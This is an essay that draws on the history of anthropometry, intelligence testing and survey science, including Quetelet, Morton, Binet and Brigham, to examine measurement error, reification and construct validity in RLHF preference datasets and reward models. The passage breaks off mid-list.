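# Lessons from the history of human measurement for building preference datasets

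## What preference datasets record and where their methods come from

A preference dataset records human judgements about which of several AI outputs is better, or how good each one is. AI companies use these datasets to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to rank finished models. The judgements come from annotators, who are usually paid.

Researchers in body measurement, mental testing and opinion polling have been describing people with numbers for about two centuries. They made well-documented mistakes and devised safeguards against some of them. Whether those mistakes and safeguards apply to AI depends on what a preference dataset contains.

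### From one judgement to a trained model

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how much two answers can differ in style alone, using two chatbot replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that panic is a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and tells the person to rest.

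An annotator reads both replies and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, so annotators had to lean one way. Annotators work from a long document of instructions, which the developer and the company supplying the annotators have agreed on in advance. Before training, developers usually discard the degree of preference and keep only which reply won. Each record then holds a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, which is the format Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes for its customers. The preferred response need not be correct, since the annotator only chose it over one alternative and both may have been wrong.

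The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each reply a single score, so that replies people chose tend to score higher than replies they rejected. The training formula comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose procedure later models followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the final stage. Annotators don't need to read the answers in that final stage because the reward model scores them. Some newer methods skip the reward model and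 train directly on the pairs, but they use the same human judgements.

### Annotation, value elicitation and benchmarks

In RLHF annotation, as in the presentation example, people judge particular replies. In value elicitation, they say directly what they value or how an AI system should behave, through surveys, dilemmas or deliberation. Anthropic, for instance, has experimented with training a model on principles written by outside groups. A participant in such an exercise might say that a chatbot should comfort distressed users, yet never see a reply that tries to.

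A preference benchmark is a test or leaderboard that ranks AI systems or reward models by agreement with human preferences. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), members of the public type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching its paid service for companies. Other benchmarks check how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

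A fault in annotation changes how a model behaves. The same fault in a benchmark changes which model looks best to buyers and developers, and in value elicitation it distorts the account of what the public wants.

### What human preferences are still for

Developers no longer rely on human judgements alone. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, they now train on the result of the check. For much of the rest they use AI feedback, in which a language model, rather than a human annotator, compares the replies, sometimes using a written list of principles or a marking scheme for each prompt. AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, occasionally above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

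Developers still use human preferences for evaluation and to judge qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a training-data summary dated July (Google, 2026) both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

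The same textbook gives a rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. The claim about human data seems less safe than the claim about AI-generated preferences. Lambert warns elsewhere in the book that preference data can favour long or flattering answers, partly because people favour them. These are biases, and collecting more of the same judgements will not remove them.

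### Three older fields

Anthropometry is the measurement of the human body, such as its height, weight, chest and skull. It became a statistical science in the 1830s, when the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet began compiling measurements of large groups and looking for patterns in them. Armies measured recruits, and in the 1880s the Paris police official Alphonse Bertillon used bodily measurements to identify repeat offenders. The English scientist Francis Galton opened a laboratory at a London exhibition in 1884, where visitors paid threepence for a record of their height, grip and eyesight. Other anthropometrists measured skulls to rank races.

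Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence scale in 1905 to help French schools find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists tested about 1.7 million army recruits during the First World War, and schools, employers and clinics took up testing in the following decades. Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so psychometricians had to argue over what a score meant, and much of the vocabulary of measurement comes from those arguments.

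Survey science collects answers from a sample of people to describe a larger population. George Gallup founded his polling institute in 1935 and sold results to newspapers, while governments came to rely on sample surveys for figures on work, income and health. In 1932, the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the graded survey scale running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and annotators now use versions of it to compare AI replies.

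### Construct, instrument, reliability, validity

Suppose a man steps on a bathroom scale to find out how healthy he is. Health is the *construct*, the quality he wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The scale is the *instrument*. In annotation, the instrument is the whole task, including its instructions and interface. If he steps on the scale three times and it reads 80 kilograms each time, it has high *reliability*, meaning that repeated measurements agree. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Here the support is weak, because an athlete and someone seriously ill can weigh the same. The scale works, but the man is wrong to treat his weight as a measure of his health. Similarly, annotators could agree every time that the warmer reply is better, and a developer could still be wrong to call what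 they agreed on "helpfulness".

Psychometricians and survey researchers often write a measurement as a sum:

observed value = true value + systematic error + random error

A scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has systematic error, and one whose readings vary randomly between weighings has random error. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the systematic error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) adapt this model to human labelling by splitting the variation in labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator and a remainder. They tested it on judgements about the logical relation between two sentences, a task quite different from judging preferences. But they also ask whether a task has one true label for everybody or a separate one for each person. That question is hard to avoid for preferences because, while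 a person has one weight, two replies to the same prompt may have no single correct ranking.

### Three assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out what RLHF takes for granted about annotators' answers:

1. The annotator has a preference about the replies.
2. The task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the truth.

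Each can fail in the presentation example. An annotator with no view on how to calm a stranger still has to choose an answer. Another with a firm view may take "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "comforting", and the dataset records both answers under the same label. If half the annotators like bluntness and half dislike it, the average describes none of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the assumptions as true to varying degrees. The assumptions hold reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many annotation tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one reply is plainly better. The assumptions are more doubtful for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, on which behavioural scientists have long found people answering without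 an opinion or forming one on the spot.

AI researchers have directed most of their criticism at the third assumption, arguing that disagreement may reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the other two come first, since no method of combining answers can help if the answers are not preferences. This seems logically right, but how much it matters in practice depends on the share of contested questions in a commercial dataset, which outsiders can rarely find out.

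### What RLHF inherited

Some of these ideas are much older than AI. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces them through philosophy, economics and control engineering. It separates *assumptions*, which are explicit in a theory, from *presumptions*, which practitioners adopt without stating them.

They list four assumptions. They find the first, that human preferences exist, already in Aristotle. The second, that all preferences can be quantified, took longer to establish. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 told readers to weigh a good or an evil by its probability, Jeremy Bentham wanted to measure everything in life on one scale, and an essay by Frank Ramsey, published in 1931, made the idea quantitative. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a single numerical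 function can represent them. One axiom requires that the person can compare any two options, and another requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The remaining two assumptions, that a higher reward means better behaviour and that a best solution exists, come from reinforcement learning and control theory.

On this account, RLHF wrongly treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. A cost in control engineering is something like the energy a machine uses, which an engineer can measure and reduce to a known minimum. "Reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning, and in reinforcement learning it means a number that the system is trained to maximise. Engineers expect both to be stable, so that the same action in the same situation always returns the same number. But preferences change with time, with context and even with the work of annotating.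 RLHF still turns them into a reward and applies optimisation methods whose mathematical guarantees assume a fixed reward. In the lecture, Lambert says that essentially none of the 1947 conditions hold in RLHF.

The six presumptions are closer to daily practice:

- finite data are enough to find optimal solutions in complex environments;
- changes in people's preferences do not spoil the reward as a target;
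- choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values;
- one model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences;
- the only preferences in the model are those in the data collected for the purpose;
- training extracts preferences uniformly, so that a choice about healthcare counts like a choice about food.

The paper is a history of ideas, and a doubtful premise in a technique's history does not show that the technique fails. In his textbook, Lambert calls RLHF crucial to ChatGPT's success. The paper is most useful for the questions it raises, including whether annotators working under instructions follow those instructions or their own values. Lambert repeated that question almost word for word in the textbook's September 2026 edition, still listing it as an open question.

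### Total survey error

Psychometrics and survey research have contributed little to these methods. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) express surprise that AI researchers have used survey methodology so little, since annotation tasks closely resemble web surveys. Both need accurate answers from the right people.

Survey researchers organise these needs in a framework called total survey error, which treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. Its two branches are measurement, which covers what researchers ask and how people answer, and representation, which covers whom they ask. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for pollsters, applies the framework to labelling. The last column below applies it to the nervous speaker.

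| Source of error | In a survey | In labelling | In the presentation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: validity | Does the question measure the construct? | Does the label reflect the concept? | "Better" may mean warmer, not more helpful |
| Measurement: error in answering | Interviewers influence answers | Annotators differ in habits and care | A tired annotator keeps picking the left-hand reply |
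| Representation: coverage | The list of people to draw from has gaps | Some people never become annotators | Nobody on the platform is over seventy |
| Representation: sampling | Which people does the researcher select? | Which annotators does the developer employ? | The vendor assigns whoever is free that week |

Dataset builders also have to choose which items to label. If no prompt comes from a person in distress, the dataset will contain no judgements about how to respond to such a person, however carefully the builders word the questions and choose the annotators.

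Annotation differs from answering a survey in other ways too. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, and then stop, while annotators judge a series of similar items, often until they choose to quit. A pollster wants to know what proportion of a population holds a view, whereas a developer wants a model that predicts judgements on replies nobody has labelled yet. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on a single item need not mirror the population, but that the dataset as a whole should represent its views. Someone must therefore name the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the dataset should represent. For specialised work, such as checking medical answers, expertise may matter more than representativeness.

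*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also adapts the framework to AI judges, under the name total evaluation error. In one test, three AI judges rated 141 chatbot responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. A developer who relies on a single AI judge would see none of the variation between judges, no matter how many items that judge rated. These figures concern only reliability. Messing notes that determining which judge was right requires an outside standard, such as labels from people.

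## Reification: treating a summary or a category as a thing

Reification means treating a statistical summary or an adopted category as if it were a thing that exists independently of its measurement. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill described the tendency to believe that "whatever received a name must be an entity or being". *The Real Error of Cyril Burt*, a commentary on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quotes this line. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called reification the fallacy of misplaced concreteness.

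Suppose the average household in a town has 2.3 people. If a clerk miscounted, the figure contains a measurement error. An engineer who plans the water supply as though every house held 2.3 people is idealising, because she knows the assumption is false and will drop it if the supply falls short. Leaving out the residents' ages and incomes is abstraction, which every measurement requires. A housing minister who concludes that the town has a natural household size of 2.3, from which a family of six departs, is reifying the average. A recount would not correct this mistake, because the minister could make it with an accurate figure.

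Scientists often treat abstractions as concrete things, and are right to do so. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of gravity, which people describe as pulling objects to the ground. Treating an abstraction this way is a mistake when there is no evidence for it. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) distinguish two attitudes to measured concepts. A realist about "hospital quality" thinks it existed before anyone measured it. A nominalist thinks the phrase is a convenient name for a set of figures, and can use the figures without assuming that they measure a real thing.

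### Quetelet's average man

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century knew that averaging many poor observations could give a good estimate. The Athenaeum, a London weekly, explained in a review of Quetelet that when many people measure the sun's altitude, their errors differ, so the mean comes close to the truth. Such errors typically form a bell curve, with many small errors, few large ones, and about as many too high as too low. Averaging works here because the sun has one altitude at a given moment.

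Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, traces Quetelet's central ideas to the mathematicians and astronomers he met in Paris in 1823. In 1831 Quetelet introduced the "average man", compared him to a body's centre of gravity and called him a fictitious being. This was still an idealisation. In the 1840s he went further, using the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and the heights of 100,000 French conscripts. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

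1. If someone measures one man's chest thousands of times, a little clumsily, the results form a bell curve around its true size.
2. The chests of thousands of different soldiers, each measured once, form the same curve.
3. The soldiers therefore resemble imperfect copies of one model, as if a thousand sculptors had copied the same statue.
4. The mean is the model, and the differences between soldiers are errors that accidental causes introduced.

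The third step fails because a bell curve also appears when many small, separate influences add up, as diet, ancestry and illness do in a human body, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the process that produced it. The soldiers' mean also isn't an estimate of one object's true size, because the 5,738 measurements are of different chests, whereas the observations of the sun are all of the same object.

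The fit impressed Galton, who reprinted the soldiers' figures in *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and wrote of the "marvellous accordance between fact and theory". By then the average man had become, in Jahoda's account, a genuine type for a nation or race, and Quetelet thought him the most moral, intelligent and beautiful of men. In *Life on the Bell Curve* (Fleming and Porter, 2004), the historian Theodore Porter says that Quetelet's average became more real than the people it was calculated from, and represented what nature intended. Differences between people were now seen as departures from what they were meant to be. Yet few people may be close to the average in every respect, as the US Air Force found in the 1950s when it looked for pilots of average build.

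Quetelet's curve was still useful. Among French conscripts, he found more men just under the minimum height for service than the curve predicted, and fewer just above it. He inferred that about 2,000 men had escaped the army by making themselves look shorter. This inference relies on heights varying smoothly, but he could have made it without supposing that there was an ideal Frenchman.

Galton thought the average was mediocre, and he reified categories instead. He assumed that Irishmen, prostitutes and murderers each formed a type, then made a composite of each type by exposing several people's faces on one photographic plate. The composites looked like portraits of individuals. Even knowing how Galton made them, Porter finds it hard to believe that the people they seem to show never existed.

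### Morton's skulls

The Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton collected about a thousand human skulls and measured the volume of their brain cavities. For *Crania Americana* (1839) he filled them with white pepper seed. The seeds were light and compressed easily, which made the results vary, so he later switched to lead shot. He sorted the skulls into five races and published an average for each. The averages measured with seed ranged from 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians" down to 78 for "Ethiopians", his term for Africans.

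Gould reanalysed the figures in 1978 and made them famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accepted the shot measurements as accurate and calculated that, when Morton switched from seed to shot, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches and the Caucasian average by only 1.8. Because a merely imprecise method should have affected every group about equally, Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed tightly into Caucasian skulls and loosely into African ones.

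In *The Mismeasure of Science*, Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011) remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacities Morton had published. They judged that he had mismeasured seven, and those errors did not favour white skulls. They also found mistakes in Gould's work. For example, he had claimed that Morton never reported averages for separate Native American peoples, but *Crania Americana* reports them at least 12 times. They concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data.

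Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement could not have settled the matter, because it confirmed the shot figures, which Gould had never doubted, and his charge concerned the seed figures. This objection seems correct, but it doesn't answer everything in the 2011 paper. Lewis and colleagues had also compared seed and shot figures for individual Native American skulls, the only ones with published seed figures, and found changes ranging from a fall of 10 cubic inches to a rise of 12, with no apparent pattern across peoples. The journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond to Weisberg and Paul, but they declined, saying that their original paper covered the issues.

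Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, found handwritten seed measurements for at least 51 skulls in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Morton later measured 42 of these skulls with shot. The table compares the average rises from seed to shot in the skulls measured both ways with those in Gould's reconstruction.

| Morton's group | Rise reconstructed by Gould (cubic inches) | Rise in skulls measured both ways (cubic inches) | Skulls measured both ways |
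|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 |
| Malay | not analysed | 4.3 | 13 |
| Mongolian | not analysed | 2.0 | 2 |

The measurements of the African skulls rose less than those of the Caucasian skulls, the reverse of what Gould's theory predicts. Mitchell's simpler explanation for Gould's gap is that Morton had borrowed many skulls in 1839 and returned them, so Gould was comparing 29 African skulls measured with seed to 18 measured with shot, and 49 Caucasian skulls to 19. Five African skulls are too few to clear Morton, and much of the seed data is still missing. But no surviving measurement supports the charge against him, and it is probably wrong.

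### Accurate numbers in bad categories

If Morton measured accurately, his averages correctly describe the skulls he put in each group, but they don't show that the groups were natural units. Lewis and colleagues, who defend his measurements, point out that human variation is mostly continuous, that most of it lies within populations, and that skull capacity largely follows climate. Morton's "American" average of 79 cubic inches pooled peoples from the Arctic to the tropics, some of whom, as he noted, came close to his Caucasian average.

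The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had similar data and reached the opposite conclusion. In 1836 he published measurements of 248 skulls, by the weight of millet seed each could hold. He never calculated averages by race, which would have put Europeans highest at 39.6 ounces and Africans lowest at 37.2. He looked at the ranges instead, roughly 28 to 57 ounces for Europeans and 25 to 54 for Africans, and saw no grounds for ranking any group. A year later he had 489 skulls, and in that larger set Malays have the lowest average, by a few hundredths of an ounce. Mitchell observes that neither man justified his choice of statistic.

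The inference from skull capacity to intelligence also needed its own evidence, because a skull's volume, measured with lead shot, cannot support it. Mitchell describes capacity as a proxy that people used to rank races by intellect, whereas Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton himself equated capacity with intellect.

Lewis and colleagues argue that the case shows good methods can shield results from a scientist's prejudice, and they seem to be right about the skull volumes. But the same methods did not protect the choice of groups or the conclusions people drew from them. Preference data have the same limitation. If a developer has new annotators rejudge a sample of replies, much as Lewis and colleagues remeasured the skulls, agreement would support the recorded choices but not the category "harmful" or "preferred by humans".

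### Categories taken as given in preference data

AI researchers often write of "human preference" in the singular. *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models, checks two reward models, one proprietary and one public, against "real human preference". The proprietary model picked the reply that people had chosen in 74% of coding pairs and 88% of mathematics pairs, and the public model did so in 57% and 71%. *DualEval* therefore describes the proprietary model as more "human-aligned". The figures show only how often each model agreed with particular voters on 891 pairs, after ties were removed. Both models did best on mathematics, where an answer can simply be right, which suggests that "human preference" covers different things in different subjects.

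*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that averaging preferences into one reward model erases conflicts between people. It cites an argument that developers, in doing so, pass off their own values as universal. Such a reward model partly resembles the average man. A company that releases one model has to settle on one compromise, but it need not believe that the compromise is what humanity wants. It reifies the average only if it starts to describe the compromise that way.

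Harm categories raise a similar problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses "toxicity" to illustrate the difference between a construct and the procedure for labelling it, and advises practitioners to consult existing research before inventing a labelling scheme. But once a dataset has a column headed "toxic", readers can easily mistake the entries for facts about the text. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, although the prompts had not changed. The verdict stayed the same for the other four-fifths, so the category was hardly arbitrary, but a fixed list of harmful prompts would not have shown which entries depended on the choice of annotators.

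Demographic categories are the closest parallel with Morton, because researchers have tested them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings, giving it the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying number, or both. When the model had been trained on a person's other ratings, the demographic details improved its predictions, but the identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference.

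Demographic details gave the model almost no advantage over the text alone when it predicted ratings from people who were not in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually. If race and education revealed how people in a group rate texts, those details should have improved predictions for new annotators too.

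Demographic categories can still be useful. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that they explain little on tasks such as judging word similarity, but that disagreement on socially charged material often reflects people's social perspective. It also warns against the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what is true of a group is true of each member. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found some signal in demographic attributes. Its model learned a position for each annotator from the full combination of their attributes, and when these positions were plotted, people with associate degrees formed a noticeably tighter cluster than other education groups. But the model was trained on how these people labelled, so the cluster is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about someone new would be.

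Developers can let others check such categories. For one of the five datasets, 104 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations and could answer "unsure". Each conversation has about a hundred ratings, so anyone can see how much the ratings depend on the rater.

### Is a reward score reified?

The argument that developers reify the reward model's score has four premises:

1. The score summarises choices that particular annotators made, under particular instructions and on a particular interface.
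2. Training would produce a score whether or not a single quality lay behind those choices.
3. Developers treat the score as the amount of some quality, such as alignment, that a reply has independently of this procedure.
4. They lack independent evidence that the quality exists.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) finds that designers can lead people to answer as a training algorithm assumes they will, so the choices partly reflect the interface. The second premise is also true, because the procedure assigns numbers to whatever choices it receives, just as any set of chest measurements has a mean. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six separate dimensions of preference, which would make little sense if the score were known to measure one thing. Lambert writes that modelling preferences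 at best compresses many dimensions into a single number.

People can reasonably disagree about the third premise. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains a reward model on people's choices between plans for repairing damage that an AI agent has done, then selects the plan with the highest "learned alignment score". The score is a prediction of annotators' choices, but its name presents it as a quantity of alignment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) is more careful. It assumes that an ideal set of quality dimensions and weights underlies each comparison, but states that this is an assumption and that the weights change with context. This is closer to Quetelet's 1831 description of the average man as a fictitious being than to his later description of the average man as a type.

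Engineers can reply that they need only a useful target. On this nominalist view, a reward score is a tool, and it works if the trained model is better. Quetelet's study of conscripts is a good precedent, since he detected the draft-dodging without needing the average man to be real. The penalty that keeps a model close to its original version also counts against the third premise, since developers would need the penalty less if they trusted the score everywhere.

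The engineer's reply that a score is only a useful target seems to answer the charge as far as training goes. But it requires some account of what "better" means, and if the only check is another round of preference votes, the score has been shown to be useful only for winning votes. The reply also doesn't justify the names given to scores. A buyer who reads that one model is more "aligned" than another will assume that someone measured alignment, and the reply gives no grounds for that belief. The fourth premise then matters, and it has to be checked separately for each score.

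### What would show that a quality is real

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that consistent, coherent and predictive measurements are evidence that the underlying construct is real. Some psychologists defend personality traits on the same grounds. This standard is reasonable but easy to apply to the wrong claim. Morton's shot measurements were consistent, but they were evidence only of each skull's volume. Coherence can also mislead. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet psychologists still dispute whether the general factor of intelligence is a thing or a summary of that pattern.

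Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of an individual's preference: the answer stays the same over time, stays the same under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. A quality of replies, such as helpfulness, needs different evidence. A helpfulness score for replies like the two to the nervous speaker would deserve more trust if separate groups of annotators, using different interfaces, ranked the replies in the same order. It would deserve still more if people who received the higher-scoring reply slept better before their presentations or gave better ones. Researchers would also have to rule out simpler explanations, for instance by checking that the advantage remained between replies of equal length and warmth.

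## Construct validity: the lesson of intelligence testing

Psychologists worked out what counts as evidence of construct validity largely through intelligence tests, which they built for one purpose and then interpreted as measuring something else.

### Binet and Simon's scale

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet and Simon had the narrow aim of determining whether a child was "normal or retarded", in the language of the time. They studied only the child's present state. They did not ask whether a difficulty was congenital or acquired, or predict whether it would last.

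Binet and Simon's scale is a series of short tests in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child tells a piece of chocolate from a wooden cube by sight. The examiner then compares the child's results with what ordinary children of various ages can do. Galton had thought intelligence depended on sharp senses, according to Minton's introduction to the paper (1998). Binet and Simon thought judgement mattered far more, and pointed out that Helen Keller was deaf and blind but very intelligent.

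Binet and Simon also wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because intellectual qualities cannot be laid against one another as lengths can. The scale could only rank children, which was enough for practical purposes. They were less cautious elsewhere in the paper. They believed that they had excluded the effects of schooling and were testing "natural intelligence" alone, because the child had nothing to read or write. A reader could easily take "natural" to mean "inborn", although Binet and Simon had declined to say where a child's difficulties came from.

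Many American psychologists did read the scale that way. Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey institution for children with intellectual disabilities, brought it to the United States in 1908 and attributed low scores mainly to heredity. In 1916 Lewis Terman at Stanford University published a revision, the Stanford-Binet, which gave each child a single score, the intelligence quotient. A ten-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old scored 80. Terman knew that upbringing could affect scores, but this score looked much more like a fixed property of the child than Binet's ranking had.

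### The Army tests

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes led a committee that wrote tests to help the army place recruits. Its members included Terman and Goddard, as *From the US Military to American Prisons* recounts. Individual examinations like Binet's were far too slow, so the committee designed group tests that let one examiner test 200 men at once. Men who could read English took a test called Alpha. The others took Beta, as did many who scored very badly on Alpha. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) report in *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* that 483,469 men took Beta.

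Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped with the testing, reproduced both tests in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). Alpha had eight parts. Men worked out how long a truck would take to go 42 miles at 3 miles an hour, continued the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and marked "vilify" and "praise" as the same or opposite. For the information test, they had to know that Crisco was a food product and that Pierce Arrow cars came from Buffalo. Brigham conceded that this part probably penalised women, because it drew heavily on sport and machinery.

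Beta had seven tasks that required no English, including mazes and pictures with a missing part. The examiner mimed the instructions at a blackboard, while orderlies went round the room using only a few phrases, such as "Good" and "Hurry up". Some men took the tests in mess halls or storage buildings, and some sat on the floor. Few careers depended on the results. According to Warne and colleagues, the army discharged 0.5% of examinees after individual testing and sent another 1.25% to labour or training units, but it rejected nobody on a test score alone.

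The names of the parts were poor guides to what they measured, but a misnamed part could still be useful for sorting people. In the test of "practical judgment", men chose the best answer to questions such as why beef is better food than cabbage. Brigham thought its sixteen questions did not measure practical judgment "in any sense", and this part was the worst at telling officers from enlisted men. He still defended it because it was the best at telling enlisted men from residents of institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. He suspected those residents fell for the silly answer that each question included.

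### Brigham's conclusions about immigrants

Brigham converted the results of Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations to a single scale from 0 to 25. He then grouped the foreign-born white recruits by how long they had lived in the United States.

| Years in the United States | Men | Average score | Share graded on Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6 to 10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% |
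| 11 to 15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16 to 20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% |

White recruits born in the United States averaged 13.77, almost the same as immigrants who had been there for over twenty years. An obvious explanation is that people do better on American tests after living in America. The army's official report had left the question open, but Brigham rejected this explanation, reasoning as follows:

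1. The tests measure inborn intelligence, so any gain from living in America would be an error in the tests.
2. Such a gain would come from language and education, and would therefore appear in Alpha scores but not in Beta scores.
3. In fact, scores rose by about the same amount on both, 1.12 points on Alpha and 1.11 on Beta.
4. The tests are therefore sound, and recent immigrants were born less intelligent than earlier ones.

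The second step is the weakest. Beta required no English, but a man could still get better at it by growing used to pencils, diagrams, American objects and time limits. The data also could not have supported the conclusion. The army tested everyone within a couple of years, so the men who had spent the least time in America were also the most recent arrivals. Brigham would have needed to test the same men again years later to separate the effect of living in America from a change in who was coming.

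Brigham considered whether the tests rewarded a "typically American" attitude. He replied that this would be fortunate, because inability to cope with a typically American situation was an undesirable trait. That may be a reason to test how well immigrants have adjusted to America, but it gives no reason to think that adjustment is inborn. Brigham had in effect answered the objection by switching to a different construct, adjustment to America, but he still drew his conclusions about inborn intelligence.

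He explained the supposed decline by race. He divided Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races, using his own estimates of each country's percentages, and admitted he was a novice in anthropology. He ranked the Nordics highest and Black Americans lowest, and predicted that American intelligence would fall as the groups mixed. In 1924 Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University, reviewed the book and wrote that many such tests had "degenerated into funds for propaganda", a passage reprinted in Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions*. Congress tightened its immigration quotas the same year, though scholars still dispute how much the tests contributed.

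In *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups* (1930), Brigham retracted his earlier conclusions and described his own study as "without foundation". He now thought the parts of the Army tests measured different things, so adding up their scores made no sense. He also thought a test could fairly compare only people who had had equal opportunities to learn the language it was written in. He accused psychologists of a "naming fallacy", in which they assumed that a test score measured whatever faculty the test's name suggested.

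### A defence of the Army tests

Brigham's retraction does not show that the tests measured nothing, though Gould came close to claiming this in *The Mismeasure of Man*. He called it "ludicrous" to believe that Beta measured intelligence, arguing that the men were frightened and confused, the time limits were too short, and many scored zero because they did not understand the instructions.

Warne and colleagues checked these claims against the army's records. On average, about 5% of men scored zero on any one part of Beta. This figure probably understates the problem, because it comes from men who could also take Alpha. Among Beta examinees generally, 4% scored below 10 out of 118. Gould had also quoted an officer at one camp who distrusted the scores, but did not mention that his was the only unfavourable report of the fourteen from that camp.

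They also point to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha scores and at 0.73 with Stanford-Binet scores. When Warne and colleagues gave Beta to 205 American students, the scores correlated at 0.38 with the students' self-reported college admissions results and at 0.14 with their self-reported grades. The reliability of the total score was only 0.49, which is low for a test used to judge individuals.

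This is a good answer to Gould, but it does not support Brigham's argument, which required Beta to measure inborn intelligence. Warne and colleagues conclude that Beta measured *developed* intelligence, which schooling and surroundings can change. Some of their evidence is also ambiguous. Beta scores rose with years of schooling, with a typical correlation of 0.55, but this could happen because intelligent children stayed at school longer or because school taught children to do tests. Warne and colleagues also found that, among white recruits with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born on both tests, which counts directly against Brigham.

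### A network of predictions

Nobody can check an intelligence test against intelligence itself. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a theory about how it relates to other things, at least some of which researchers can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. Researchers support an interpretation of a score by testing the predictions that follow from it. If Beta measured inborn intelligence, for example:

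- men with high Beta scores should do well on other intelligence tests;
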